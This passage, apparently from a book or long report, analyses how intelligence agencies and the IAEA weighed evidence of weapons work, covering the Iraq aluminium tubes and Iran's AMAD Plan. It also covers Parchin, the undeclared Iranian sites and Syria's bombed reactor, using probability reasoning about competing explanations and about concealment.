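The two sides were partly answering different questions. CIA analysts asked whether Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges. Every agency agreed that it could, and the CIA told policymakers so when it reported the disagreement. The Energy Department asked which use the tubes suited better, the comparison that a likelihood ratio requires.

Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers building centrifuges would choose this alloy and exact size 2% of the time, and engineers resuming Iraq's rocket production would choose them 80% of the time. An analyst who first thought the two uses equally likely should then put the chance that the tubes were for centrifuges at about 2%. If the tight tolerances were five times as likely in a centrifuge order as in a rocket order, that chance rises to about 11%. With these figures, the tolerances are evidence of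 a nuclear purpose, but the tubes as a whole are still evidence against one.

Expertise was unevenly spread as well. The CIA relied on the Army's specialists for its view that the tubes would make bad rocket bodies, but those specialists were wrong about a rocket that Iraq had been making for years. Their judgement seemed to rule out the main alternative use, which made the CIA more confident in its own reading of the tubes. Albright criticises the vote because agencies with no knowledge of centrifuges far outnumbered those that had some. The intelligence community had a standing committee of nuclear specialists, but an official he consulted said it never evaluated the tubes.

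Past experience also strongly influenced the analysts. US intelligence had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and in 2002 analysts feared doing so again. The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to start from the hypothesis that Iraq was hiding something, but found that the hypothesis had hardened into a presumption. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely cover story. But Iraq would have said so whether or not it was true, so the statement should have left the analysts' suspicion roughly unchanged. The commission wrote that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

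Sources disagree about whether politics also played a part. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analyst's judgement. Albright notes that senior officials had apparently declared their view before the final vote, and says some agencies may have voted with the administration. Several analysts inside the government also described pressure not to speak publicly. That pressure could exist without changing their assessments, so their account does not flatly contradict the commission's finding.

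The Energy Department, which was right about the tubes, still agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, activity at suspect sites, reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, and signs that Iraq was bringing its old nuclear scientists back together. Only the State Department's bureau disagreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

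The survey group found that many former nuclear staff still had government jobs that could preserve their skills, and that Saddam Hussein had raised salaries in the late 1990s at the two bodies that employed them. But it found nothing to show that their work was meant to support a new centrifuge programme. Sources who reported on the magnets had said before the war that Iraq probably wanted them for missiles.

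## Research and experiments relevant to a bomb

Nine of the twelve subjects in the annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) concern research and experiments, from computer calculations to studies of a missile warhead. For each one, the Agency had to ask which use the work suited better, as the US Energy Department had asked about the aluminium tubes. It put most of its questions to Iran in 2014 and 2015, and Iran usually answered either that the work had a civil or conventional military purpose or that nobody had done it.

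Inspectors can check a claimed purpose. If engineers developed something for an industry, the industry should have wanted it when the work began. The amount of work should suit the need, and the product should be about as precise as the job requires. It isn't enough that the claimed use exists somewhere in the world. But this check works only if the state is willing to discuss the use it claims, and activities vary widely in how many uses they have besides a bomb. Physics departments everywhere calculate how neutrons behave, while hardly anyone except a bomb designer needs to know the yield of a compressed uranium sphere.

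### Published papers and a thesis

Reactor designers and bomb designers both need to know how neutrons travel through materials. The IAEA searched the scientific literature and found papers on the subject by groups at two Iranian universities, Shahid Beheshti and Amir Kabir. Other Iranian papers contained models of how explosives detonate and how the shaped charges used in armour-piercing munitions form their jets. The IAEA acknowledged that such studies are common in reactor physics and conventional weapons research.

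Iran told the Agency in October 2014 that the neutron papers came from the work of one person, who had written a doctoral thesis, and the following April it showed inspectors the thesis, in Farsi. Doctoral work is an ordinary reason for such papers to exist, and open publication counts a little in Iran's favour, since governments don't usually let people publish bomb research. But a thesis isn't evidence of who else wanted the results. A member state told the Agency that in 2005 a senior official of SADAT, the body that took over some of the AMAD Plan's work, had asked Shahid Beheshti University for help with calculations on a uranium sphere compressed by explosives.

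Iran said that the explosives modelling served conventional weapons and was therefore outside the Agency's concern. When inspectors pressed, Iran said it could not discuss the work because the work had a strong conventional military side. Inspectors cannot check whether the dates, scale and precision of the modelling fit the needs of a munition they know nothing about.

Most armed forces would also refuse to discuss their munitions, so the refusal is poor evidence of guilt. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of states hiding bomb research would refuse, and 70% of states with nothing nuclear to hide would too. A refusal would then raise the probability that a state is hiding bomb research from 10% to only 12.5%. In 2015 the Agency simply noted that some of this modelling applies to conventional explosive devices.

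### Detonators

According to documents held by the Agency, Iran developed exploding bridgewire detonators in 2002 and 2003. These fire very quickly and predictably and are safer to handle than many other types. The Agency regarded them as an integral part of any programme to build an implosion bomb. In 2011 it accepted that they had non-nuclear applications, "albeit few".

Iran had said in 2008 that it developed the detonators for civil and conventional military purposes. It gave the Agency a 2005 conference paper by two Iranian researchers and a foreign document that described a civilian use. Iran did not explain why it needed the detonators itself until 2014, when it gave two reasons.

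Iran gave safety as one reason for its detonator programme. It said its Ministry of Defence had decided in December 2000 to develop safer detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, and it listed five such accidents. The Agency found that the list did not fit the period and had nothing to do with the programme. In October 2015 Iran produced a table of six more accidents, which fell in the right years, but at least one did not seem to involve a detonator.

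The second list is better evidence than the first, though it still proves little. Any large military has accidents with explosives, and anyone who searches the records afterwards will find a few with suitable dates. A ministry paper from 2000 that cited the accidents as the reason for the project would have been much better evidence. Safety doesn't distinguish the two purposes very well either, because people who build bombs also want to avoid accidents. The documents describe the new detonators as safe alternatives to the type in a bomb design that a clandestine supply network had circulated.

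The other reason Iran gave was that in about 2007 its oil and gas industry had wanted the detonators for devices that cut through pipe deep in a borehole. Iran said the industry suspended this in 2008 because of the Agency's interest, and that work on single detonators for oil and gas began in 2013. The Agency judged the application "not inconsistent with specialized industry practices".

In a note to member states in 2014, Iran took this as an endorsement and declared the issue closed. The director general had been more careful, and the IAEA said in a statement that year that it would need to consider the detonators together with all the other outstanding issues, as one system. The phrase "not inconsistent" also means only that oil companies do such things. Even a genuine need that arose in 2007 cannot explain work in 2002, and in 2015 the Agency noted that Iran had not explained what it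 appeared to have done between 2000 and 2003.

The Agency finally wrote that the detonators "have characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive device", but acknowledged "a growing use" of them for civilian and conventional military purposes. This is milder than its earlier description of their non-nuclear uses as "albeit few". But growth in civilian use by 2015 has little bearing on work that Iran did in 2002.

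### Multipoint initiation

An ordinary detonator sets off an explosive at one point, and the blast spreads outwards from there. A multipoint initiation system reshapes the blast so that it converges on the core of an implosion bomb.

A member state told the Agency that Iran had a design concept for such a system. The Agency independently confirmed that the concept existed and where it came from, and nuclear-weapon states told the Agency that some known nuclear devices use the concept. According to the same member state, Iran tried the system on a hemispherical explosive charge in at least one large experiment in 2003 and recorded the result with optical fibres and a high-speed camera. The dimensions were consistent with those of the payload in Project 111, the missile study.

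In 2008 Iran said it could not understand the subject and had done nothing of the kind. By 2015 it said it had wanted the technology for a conventional weapon since the mid-1990s. It showed inspectors ring wave generators, which improve the performance of conventional munitions, including some it had filled with explosive and fired. It also said it had tried the technology on cylinders, for a conventional purpose it would not specify, but never on spheres or hemispheres. The two accounts are compatible if the 2008 denial covered only the hemispherical design, though Iran could have explained this at the time.

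The ring wave generator seems to have been real, and the Agency did not dispute its purpose. But Iran said it had tested the device by trial and error, with no set specification and few measurements. Those tests don't resemble the 2003 experiment, in which somebody carefully measured the shape of the blast. The generator therefore does not explain the experiment, and Iran did not say that it did. Iran denied doing any hemispherical work, so Iran and the Agency disagreed about whether the experiment took place.

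The Agency concluded that the technology had characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive device and to "a small number of alternative applications". It gave no separate finding on the experiment, but it corrected the location it had given in 2011, from the region of Marivan to a place called "Marivan". It returned to the subject in a May 2025 report. According to The Times of Israel's *Think tank*, Albright's institute read that report as describing four tests at Marivan with full-scale hemispherical systems that lacked only the weapons-grade uranium and the neutron source. Iran denies ever having sought a bomb.

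#### The foreign expert

The Agency also had strong indications that a foreign specialist's work had helped Iran with the initiation system and the measuring equipment. A member state said he had spent much of his career on this technology in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. Chin and Lincy write that he was reportedly a former Soviet weapons scientist. The Agency met him and read his publications. Iran confirmed that he had been in the country from 1996 to 2001, but said he was there to help produce nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form when certain explosives detonate in a closed vessel.

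Nanodiamonds are a real product, and making them takes an explosives expert and a strong vessel. Nanodiamond work would therefore explain much of what the Agency knew about him, including his publications on explosion chambers, but not work on a hemispherical charge. He also lectured in Iran on explosion physics, and he could have taught his hosts other things even if they hired him to make diamonds. Records of a nanodiamond plant, its output and its customers would have helped test this explanation, but the Agency's 2015 assessment mentions none.

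### Metal parts and neutron sources

Uranium metal has some peaceful uses, such as certain reactor fuels, but hemispheres of highly enriched uranium metal are much harder to explain. In 2005 Iran let the Agency see a 15-page document on how to turn uranium compounds into metal and produce enriched hemispheres. Iran said it had not asked for the document, which came from a clandestine supply network along with papers on centrifuges. Pakistan confirmed that an identical document existed there. The same network had sent Libya a similar package that included details of a bomb's design and construction. In 2007 a member of the network told the Agency that Iran had received design information too.

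A member state also reported that the AMAD Plan had done preparatory work on uranium components without using any nuclear material. In September 2015 Iran said it had done no metalwork specifically designed for nuclear devices, and it would not discuss similar work that had other uses. The Agency then reported no indications of activities that it could "directly trace" to the document or to the network's design information. This finding is fairly narrow, because engineers could have read the papers and designed their own parts without doing anything traceable to the network.

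Weapons designers test an implosion by replacing the core with another dense material and recording how the explosion squeezes it. These tests are called hydrodynamic experiments. Member states reported that Iran had made simulated components from materials such as tungsten, which stood in for uranium. The Agency called experiments of this kind "strong indicators of possible weapon development", and Iran did not clarify the matter in 2015. Much of the Agency's inquiry then focused on a building at the Parchin military complex where it believed an explosives chamber had stood.

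A bomb also needs a source of neutrons at its centre, and one type produces them when the explosion compresses it. The Agency had information that Iran had made capsules for such a source, had perhaps tested them, and had begun a four-year programme around 2006 to validate the design. Iran replied that it had done no work on such sources, even in theory. It described general research on neutrons, and in October 2015 it showed inspectors an institution that worked in the field. Some of the institution's research used electrical equipment that produces short neutron pulses. A laboratory could reasonably have such equipment, but its presence there is not evidence about whether somebody else was making capsules.

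Before the 2015 talks, the Agency had decided that one of its indicators for neutron sources was less telling than it had thought, and it left these sources out of its overall assessment that December. Ten years later it was much more definite. The IAEA (2025) reported having assessed that Iran had drilled and processed a disc of natural uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian, the site of the old Physics Research Centre. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report*, the Agency's report of May 2025 links this work to neutron sources that Iran built into small implosion systems and set off. The Jerusalem Post dates two tests to 15 February and 3 July 2003. The omission in 2015 therefore did not mean that the suspicion was baseless.

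### Calculations about a bomb's core

Two member states told the Agency that in 2008 and 2009 Iran had modelled a core of highly enriched uranium under shock compression and calculated the explosive yield. The Agency saw the models and the results. In 2011 it wrote that it was unclear what use such studies could have except for a nuclear explosive, and it asked Iran for an explanation.

Dahl (2014), in *Iran Fails to Address Nuclear Bomb Concerns*, reported for Reuters that Iran had missed a deadline of 25 August 2014 for information on explosives experiments and yield calculations. Talks on the two questions began only on 31 August. Iran said that nobody in the country had ever modelled a nuclear explosive, so it could not offer an innocent reason for such modelling. It could have had one, since a defence ministry might model foreign bombs to estimate the damage they would do, and Iran had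 described the Physics Research Centre as a body for defence against nuclear attack.

The Agency compared the studies it had received from member states with papers that Iranians had published openly. It noted "some similarity", including matching passages of text and some of the same dimensions and other parameters. The same people may have written both, which would make the secret studies authentic, or a forger may have borrowed from the published papers to make a fake convincing. In its published assessment, the Agency doesn't explain how it chose between these readings or how much weight it gave the similarity.

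The Agency's firmest conclusion about the research was nevertheless that Iran "conducted computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device" before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009. Elsewhere it described detonators or explosives with relevant characteristics, but this work was on the bomb itself. It called the calculations "incomplete and fragmented", which may mean that Iran never got far or that the Agency had obtained only part of Iran's work. The wording fits the first reading better.

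### Test preparations and the warhead

The Agency had information that Iran tested its detonator firing equipment over a long distance in 2002 and 2003, as if the device were at the bottom of a deep shaft. Oil engineers also fire detonators down deep holes, so the tests alone could have an innocent explanation, although Iran said its oil industry's interest began in 2007. The Agency also held a document in Farsi on the logistics and safety arrangements for a nuclear test. A second member state said these arrangements directly reflected those that nuclear-weapon states had used. It is hard to think of a conventional weapon that would need them. The Agency received no further information on this after 2011.

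Project 111 is the best documented. The documents describe six engineering groups, computer studies of at least 14 successive designs for the payload chamber and its contents, and a firing system that could set off the payload in the air or on impact. Iran said that the documents were all in electronic form and easy to fabricate, and called the material on the firing system "an animation game".

To work out what the payload was, the Agency's staff met with experts from countries that had not supplied the documents. They drew up a chart of six candidates: a biological, chemical, high-explosive or nuclear weapon, a device for producing an electromagnetic pulse, and a satellite. They rated each one, from likely to impossible, against features in the documents such as size and mass, several detonators, a high-voltage unit and a test sketch with a deep shaft. The chamber had no antenna and no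 way to release its contents, and a satellite would normally need both. In the last row, they rated each candidate against all the features together.

The experts concluded that, of the payloads that might be expected to explode in the air, they could rule out all but a nuclear one. At a meeting in Tehran in May 2008, Iran agreed that if the underlying information were true, it would amount to a programme to develop a nuclear weapon. This concession removed most of the argument about purpose and left only the question of whether the documents were genuine.

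This procedure is much better than the one that misled the CIA about the aluminium tubes, because the experts listed the rival uses, compared all of them with the same features, and judged the features together. But a list of candidates can omit the right one, as a list for the tubes would have done if it had left out rockets. Every feature also came from the same collection of documents, so a single error could affect all seven rows that agree.

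In 2015 the Agency was finally able to check some of the documents' claims against physical evidence. The documents named three workshops that had made components and mock-ups. Iran had earlier refused to let inspectors visit them, but it now showed videos of all three and invited the Agency to the two that were still operating. The Agency verified that they were the workshops named in the documents and that their capabilities matched what the documents described. This makes the documents somewhat more credible, but a forger who knew Iranian industry could have named real workshops, and a workshop able to make a mock warhead can make many other things. The Agency had learned nothing new about the firing system since 2011.

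### The dispute over authority

Most of this work could be done without uranium, which raises the legal question of whether the Agency may investigate weapons research that involves no nuclear material.

Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues in *Iran's Nuclear Program and the Legal Mandate of the IAEA* (2011) that the Agency had no mandate to report on explosives, detonators and computer models. Iran's safeguards agreement provides for safeguards on nuclear material "for the exclusive purpose of verifying that such material is not diverted" to weapons, and none of these is nuclear material. He thinks this is also why the Agency's 2011 report was so indeterminate. The agreement has no rule against such work, so the Agency had no standard to judge it by and could only express "concern".

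Joyner also argues that the research did not breach the NPT. A 1965 Soviet draft of the treaty would have forbidden states to "prepare for the manufacture" of nuclear weapons, but the final text forbids only manufacture. Joyner takes manufacture to mean physically building a device or, at its broadest, its components. He rejects William Foster's test of purpose because courts seldom infer what an accused person intends to do in the future. He writes that evidence short of construction will nearly always fit hedging at least as well as an intent to build a weapon. Japan and Germany have comparable knowledge, and nobody reports them for it.

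The point about hedging is strong, and it applies to much of the research on detonators and explosives. The comparison with Japan and Germany is weaker, because the Agency had information about a secret project connecting uranium to a missile, as well as about what Iranian engineers knew. Joyner also writes that the report contains no evidence that Iran had physically built any component of a device. The annex does describe simulated components and a prototype firing system, so his claim holds only if simulations and prototypes don't count. The drafting history doesn't settle whether they count. A ban on all preparation would have covered much peaceful nuclear technology, so negotiators had reason to avoid one whatever they thought of mock-ups.

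Laura Rockwood, a former Agency lawyer, takes the opposite view of its authority. Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019), in *IAEA Safeguards*, point to the clause on special inspections in the standard agreement, which allows the Agency to seek further information or access whenever what it has is "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". The clause does not require the Agency to show that there is nuclear material at the place it wants to see. They add that the Agency had investigated weapons work before, in Iraq and South Africa. Their main argument is that work on a bomb design is reason to doubt that a state has declared all its uranium, and checking whether the declaration is complete is clearly the Agency's job.

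The two sides differ over whether "exclusive purpose" limits what inspectors may look at or only why they may look. If it limits what they may look at, Joyner is right, and the special-inspection clause doesn't help Rockwood, because the "responsibilities" it mentions would also be limited to nuclear material. If it limits only why they may look, they may follow any evidence relevant to that purpose, which certainly includes a warhead study. The second reading makes more sense for a system meant to detect hidden programmes, but it lets the Agency ask about almost any military research that could contribute to a bomb, which is much more than many governments would knowingly have accepted.

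Mohamed ElBaradei, then the director general, said in 2005 that the Agency's legal authority to investigate weapons work was "limited, absent some nexus linking the activity to nuclear material", which favours Joyner's view. Rockwood and colleagues say that people have misunderstood him, and that the word "nexus" came from internal discussions comparing a request for a special inspection to a prosecution, in which the Agency needs a strong case to persuade a divided Board. This may be how the word arose, but ElBaradei spoke of legal authority rather than of persuading the Board, so Joyner's reading seems the more natural one.

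The Security Council partly bypassed the problem in Iran's case by requiring Iran, in 2010, to cooperate on the possible military dimensions of its nuclear programme and to give the Agency access to the sites, people and documents it asked for. In *IAEA Legal Standards*, Joyner and Ford debated the limits of the Agency's mandate, mainly on undeclared material. Joyner accepted that the Council could bind Iran but denied that it could enlarge the powers of another organisation. Even if he is right, Iran still had to cooperate. The limits of the mandate matter more for the many states about which the Council has adopted no resolution.

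Supporters of the Agency did not consider the matter entirely settled either. In December 2015 the Carnegie Endowment (2015) wrote that the Agency could pursue any credible information about undeclared nuclear activities, but also urged the Board to formally authorise the Agency to verify the bans on weapons-related work in that year's nuclear deal.

David Albright, Olli Heinonen and Orde Kittrie answered Joyner in a 2012 article that the Belfer Center carries, calling his claim dangerous. In a passage that Rockwood and colleagues cite, they warn that waiting for signs of nuclear material could be "too little too late". In 2008 the Agency told its Board that it had not detected any use of nuclear material in connection with the studies in the documents. By 2025 it had concluded that Iran used natural uranium in neutron sources for explosive tests in 2003. If that is correct, the link to nuclear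 material already existed in 2008, and a rule that required inspectors to show it before they could investigate would have kept them from looking for it.

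## Sites, traces and conduct under inspection

Iran could call documents forgeries, but physical evidence is harder to dismiss. Inspectors wipe floors and walls with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for particles of uranium, often a few thousandths of a millimetre across. A particle's isotopes show whether the uranium has been enriched, and its chemistry and shape can show whether it has passed through an industrial process. The Agency calls processed particles "anthropogenic", or man-made.

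Governments know about this method, so one with something to hide knows what to remove. Agency staff have therefore often had to work at sites that had already been cleaned, demolished or bombed, and to decide what the cleaning itself is evidence of.

### Parchin

Parchin is a large military complex near Tehran where Iran works with conventional explosives. In the early 2000s a member state told the IAEA that Iran was testing high explosives there, possibly together with nuclear material. Iran let inspectors in twice in 2005. The inspectors chose the areas to visit from satellite images and found nothing relevant. The IAEA acknowledged in 2011 that none of those areas included the building it had since come to suspect.

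According to member states, Iran installed a large cylinder at Parchin in 2000 and then constructed a building around it. The cylinder was supposedly an explosives chamber, a vessel strong enough to contain a blast. Iran later raised a bank of earth between this building and its neighbour, which suggests that it expected explosions. Commercial satellite images bought by the Agency were consistent with this account. The Agency also matched the cylinder to a chamber described in the publications of the foreign explosives expert who had worked in Iran. That chamber could contain the blast from up to 70 kg of high explosive, enough for hydrodynamic experiments, which test an implosion with a substitute core. Iran reportedly used the building until late 2003.

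The Agency asked to see the building in February 2012, and Iran did not let it in for more than three years. In the meantime, satellite images showed workers shrouding the building and removing or replacing its outer walls and part of its roof, and large amounts of liquid running out of it. Workers also demolished five other buildings or structures nearby and scraped and landscaped the ground over a wide area.

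On 20 September 2015 Yukiya Amano, then the director general, entered the building with his head of safeguards. They found no chamber or related equipment. They noticed signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section, and a ventilation system that looked incomplete. Iranian staff took the wipe samples themselves, which critics disliked. The Agency replied that it had made sure the samples came from the right place and had controlled them from then on.

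Iran said that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The IAEA found no explosive compounds or ingredients of the kind that long-term storage would have left. In October Iran presented an aerial photograph to dispute the satellite images. The IAEA then obtained new images from several sources, which again indicated a large cylindrical object at the spot in the summer of 2000. It concluded that its information "does not support Iran's statements on the purpose of the building".

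The samples support this conclusion less than they seem to. If workers had washed and rebuilt the interior, they could have removed the traces of stored chemicals. Explosive tests leave residues too, although a closed chamber would have held most of them. The lack of chemical traces therefore counts only a little against Iran's account. The satellite images are better evidence, but they show only that a cylinder was there, not what anyone did inside it.

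The samples also contained two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. The Agency reported them in a footnote and judged that two were too few to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material. People can carry particles between workplaces on clothes and tools, so whether this judgment was too cautious depends on how often two such particles would turn up in an Iranian military building with no nuclear history. The Agency gave no figure for this. It did state that the work since 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened at Parchin.

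*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) goes beyond the Agency's findings, stating that Iran tested some of its neutron sources in the Parchin chamber. *Taleghan 2*, which the Institute for Science and International Security wrote after a 2024 strike on another building at Parchin, criticizes Iran for still not answering the Agency's questions about the two sites.

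### Counting the uranium

Nobody disputes the Agency's authority to ask about uranium. By 2015 it had to decide whether the AMAD Plan had ever had its own uranium supply.

One possible source of uranium was the Gchine mine in southern Iran. Iran declared the mine in 2004 and in 2014 gave inspectors managed access, a visit under conditions that protect sensitive information. The Agency judged that the work there matched Iran's declaration and that the mine could not have produced a substantial amount of uranium before 2006, well after the AMAD Plan had ended.

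The other possible source was the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory, where Iranian scientists had made uranium metal in experiments between 1995 and 2000. In August 2011 inspectors measured the leftover metal and waste and found 19.8 kg less than the 270.7 kg that Iran had declared, a gap of about 7%. This mattered because member states had reported that the AMAD Plan had kilograms of uranium metal available, although it had not used them. The Agency rechecked the figures in 2014 and concluded that the gap was within the uncertainty of the measurements and records.

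In December 2015 the IAEA reported no indications of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond the activities that Iran had admitted after the fact, and said that any nuclear material available to the AMAD Plan would have been "within the uncertainties" of the accounts. This left open the possibility that the plan had some material. The finding was reassuring about whether Iran could have built a weapon in secret, because a few kilograms of natural uranium are no use as bomb fuel, but that amount would be plenty for making neutron sources.

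The gap opened again seven years later. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a quarterly report from that February, Iran sent the metal and waste to its uranium conversion plant and dissolved them. When inspectors checked the result in March 2022, the amount did not match the 302.7 kg Iran had declared. Iran corrected its accounts in February 2024, which balanced the conversion plant's books. But the correction meant that the laboratory waste had contained less uranium than Iran had claimed in 2003 and 2004, so some of the uranium in the original experiments must have gone elsewhere. In May 2024 the Agency told Iran that measurement error could not explain the missing amount, and by September it had told Iran that the amount was larger than the Agency had first thought.

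According to Albright and colleagues, the Agency now believes that the experiments produced about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal and that Iran used some of it for its neutron sources. Iran replies that the material cannot have gone missing because it has been under Agency seal since 2003. The seal is good evidence that nothing left the laboratory after that, but it is no evidence about the years in question, between the experiments and the sealing.

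### Four places Iran had not declared

In 2019 the Agency began asking Iran about four places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. One question concerned indications, described in IAEA (2022), that in 2003 somebody had drilled and processed a disc of natural uranium metal at "an unknown location in Iran". The Agency later placed this work at Lavisan-Shian, but it took no new samples there because Iran had levelled the site so thoroughly that the Agency expected to learn nothing from them.

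Inspectors took samples at the other three places and found processed uranium at all of them. The Agency assesses that one of these, Varamin, near Tehran, was a pilot plant from 1999 to 2003 for milling uranium ore and converting it to oxide, and that it also made green salt and centrifuge feed gas on a laboratory scale. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004, but samples from August 2020 still contained particles consistent with uranium conversion.

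In a speech to the United Nations in September 2018, Israel's prime minister named a site in Turquzabad, a warehouse district in Tehran. From early November, satellite images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground there. Samples taken in February 2019 contained natural, slightly depleted and low-enriched uranium. Some of the enriched particles contained uranium-236, an isotope that forms mainly in reactors. The Agency concluded that shipping containers at the site had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both. It believes that some of these containers came from Varamin and that in 2018 Iran moved some of them, intact, to a place that inspectors have not found.

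Even so, Varamin cannot be the only source, because the work there would not explain the enriched and depleted particles. Albright and colleagues report that the Agency now also traces material at Turquzabad to the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory.

At Marivan, where the Agency believes that Iran tested explosives for an implosion device, the particles were depleted uranium. In 2023 Iran gave a possible explanation for them, and the Agency stopped treating the matter as outstanding but did not change its view of the tests. According to Albright and colleagues' account of the Agency's May 2025 report, Iran developed housings for neutron detectors at Lavisan-Shian and used identical ones in an explosive test at Marivan in 2003, which links the two sites directly. They add that Iran was planning a "cold test" at Marivan, in which engineers set off a complete device with a core of natural or depleted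 uranium. The Agency doesn't know whether Iran carried out this test.

These findings contradict part of the 2015 conclusion. The Agency had found no indications of an undeclared fuel cycle, probably because it had not known where to look, and Varamin was part of one. But Varamin was only a small conversion plant. The Agency has not reported finding a secret plant from those years that produced highly enriched uranium, and without one the AMAD Plan had no fuel for a bomb.

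In May 2025 the Agency concluded that three of the locations, and possibly others, belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s, as quoted in Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). The sources disagree about which three. Director General Rafael Grossi named Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad in his June 2025 speech, *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. Albright and colleagues list Lavisan-Shian instead of Turquzabad, which they say was used from 2009 to 2018 to store what remained of the programme. Their list fits the dates better, since a warehouse that Iran used from 2009 is unlikely to have belonged to a programme that had ended years before.

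The Agency's conclusion does not contain the word "weapon". Albright and colleagues object that the Agency must have meant the AMAD Plan and should have named it, and that it left out about 15 other sites. The Agency was more explicit about individual activities than about the whole, because a neutron source built into an implosion system and exploded has few conceivable uses other than in a weapon. It also reported no credible indications that Iran was running such a programme in 2025.

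#### Iran's explanations

Iran answered in detail in the Permanent Mission of Iran's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It argues that the Board closed these matters in 2015, and that the new claims rest on forgeries supplied by Israel. It also offers an innocent account of what happened at each place:

| Place | What changed | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|
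| Lavisan-Shian | Site razed and levelled, 2003–04 | The city took the land for an expressway |
| Varamin | Most buildings demolished, 2004 | The site had produced sodium sulphate, and only one building changed, for a new use |
| Turquzabad | Ground scraped and containers removed, 2018 | A tenant tidied the plot at the landlord's request |
| Marivan | Buildings demolished, 2019–21 | Scavengers pulled down an abandoned building for its iron, and the bunker had been a depot for defusing munitions |

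Any one of these explanations could be true, since cities do build roads and people do steal scrap iron, but the dates are a problem. At Parchin, Turquzabad and Marivan, the work began within about a year of the Agency or Israel showing interest in the site. If an ordinary site of this kind had a 5% chance of being cleared in any given year (an invented figure), the chance of all three being cleared in that period by coincidence would be 1 in 8,000. The attention very probably prompted the clearing, and a landlord's request does not explain that timing. The dates still don't show what Iran was removing.

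Iran attributes the uranium at Turquzabad and Varamin to sabotage. Israel has carried out secret operations in Iran, so this isn't absurd. But the saboteurs would have had to scatter several different kinds of uranium at Turquzabad and another at Varamin that happened to suit a conversion plant, then rely on inspectors to find them. Sabotage also doesn't explain where the containers went. Iran said in August 2023 that it had dismantled all of them on the spot and would show the Agency where the pieces were, but by February 2025 it had not done so. Iran has a fairer point when it says the Agency could not explain particles enriched to as much as 18% either.

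The Agency's way of closing questions also gives states an incentive to clean sites thoroughly. It declared Lavisan-Shian "no longer outstanding" in January 2022, partly because Iran had cleaned the site so well that further effort seemed pointless. The questions about Varamin and Turquzabad, where sampling had found traces, stayed open. Iran cites the Lavisan-Shian closure in its defence, although the Agency never withdrew its assessment of what had happened there.

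### The bombed building in Syria

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria near the Euphrates. In April 2008 the US government said the building had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help, and released photographs that it said showed the interior. Syria said it was a military building with no connection to nuclear work.

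By then Syria had cleared away the ruins and put up a new building there. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria suggested that the uranium had come from the Israeli missiles. The Agency thought this improbable because the particles had the wrong composition and shape. It also compared the destroyed building's size and layout with those of known reactors, and found that the pumps and pipes from the river could have cooled a reactor of the alleged type. In May 2011 it concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in non-compliance the next month and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

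The Agency reached a firmer judgement about a Syrian building that no longer existed than it later did about the building it visited at Parchin. A reactor has many parts that outsiders can see, and a rival explanation has to account for all of them. Syria never described a military use that would explain the amount of cooling water at its site. An explosives chamber is only a strong cylinder in a shed, so a rival explanation has less to account for.

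The building's purpose was less clear. A reactor of this type is well suited to making plutonium, and nobody reported power lines to carry electricity from it. But Syria would have needed another plant to extract the plutonium, and nobody had found one. So US intelligence officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme.

In 2024 inspectors took samples at three other places that the Agency suspected were linked to the reactor. The Agency reported in September 2025 that the samples from one of them contained a significant number of processed natural uranium particles. Some were consistent with converting ore concentrate to uranium oxide, a step towards reactor fuel. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and in June 2025 Grossi told the Board that Syria's new leaders had agreed to give inspectors immediate, unrestricted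 access. They also told the Agency that they had no information that would explain the particles. A new government has little reason to hide what its predecessor did, but it may not know what that was.

### What concealment is evidence of

In June 2025, the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance and cited "activities consistent with concealment efforts". Its resolution has the same title as the agency's February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Concealment, like a refusal to discuss munitions, is weak evidence of weapons intent if innocent states do it too, and most states conceal something.

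Parchin would have had secrets even if Iran had never considered building a bomb. Iran also has a reason for secrecy that few other countries have. In its note of June 2025, it complained that Israel had threatened and attacked it and killed its nuclear scientists. Ten days later, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. A government in that position might refuse to show inspectors a building, or to name the people who worked there, only to protect them from attack.

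Some kinds of concealment are harder than others to explain as protection of conventional secrets. An army that wants to protect a conventional munition can lock up the equipment and the drawings, but it gains little by removing the soil, which makes more sense for a state worried that inspectors will find uranium particles. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of states hiding nuclear weapons work would strip a building before inspectors arrived, as would 30% of those hiding only conventional secrets. Seeing a stripped building would then raise a 10% suspicion of nuclear weapons work to 25%. If 60% of the first group and 5% of the second would both strip the building and scrape the ground outside, seeing both would raise the suspicion from 10% to about 57%.

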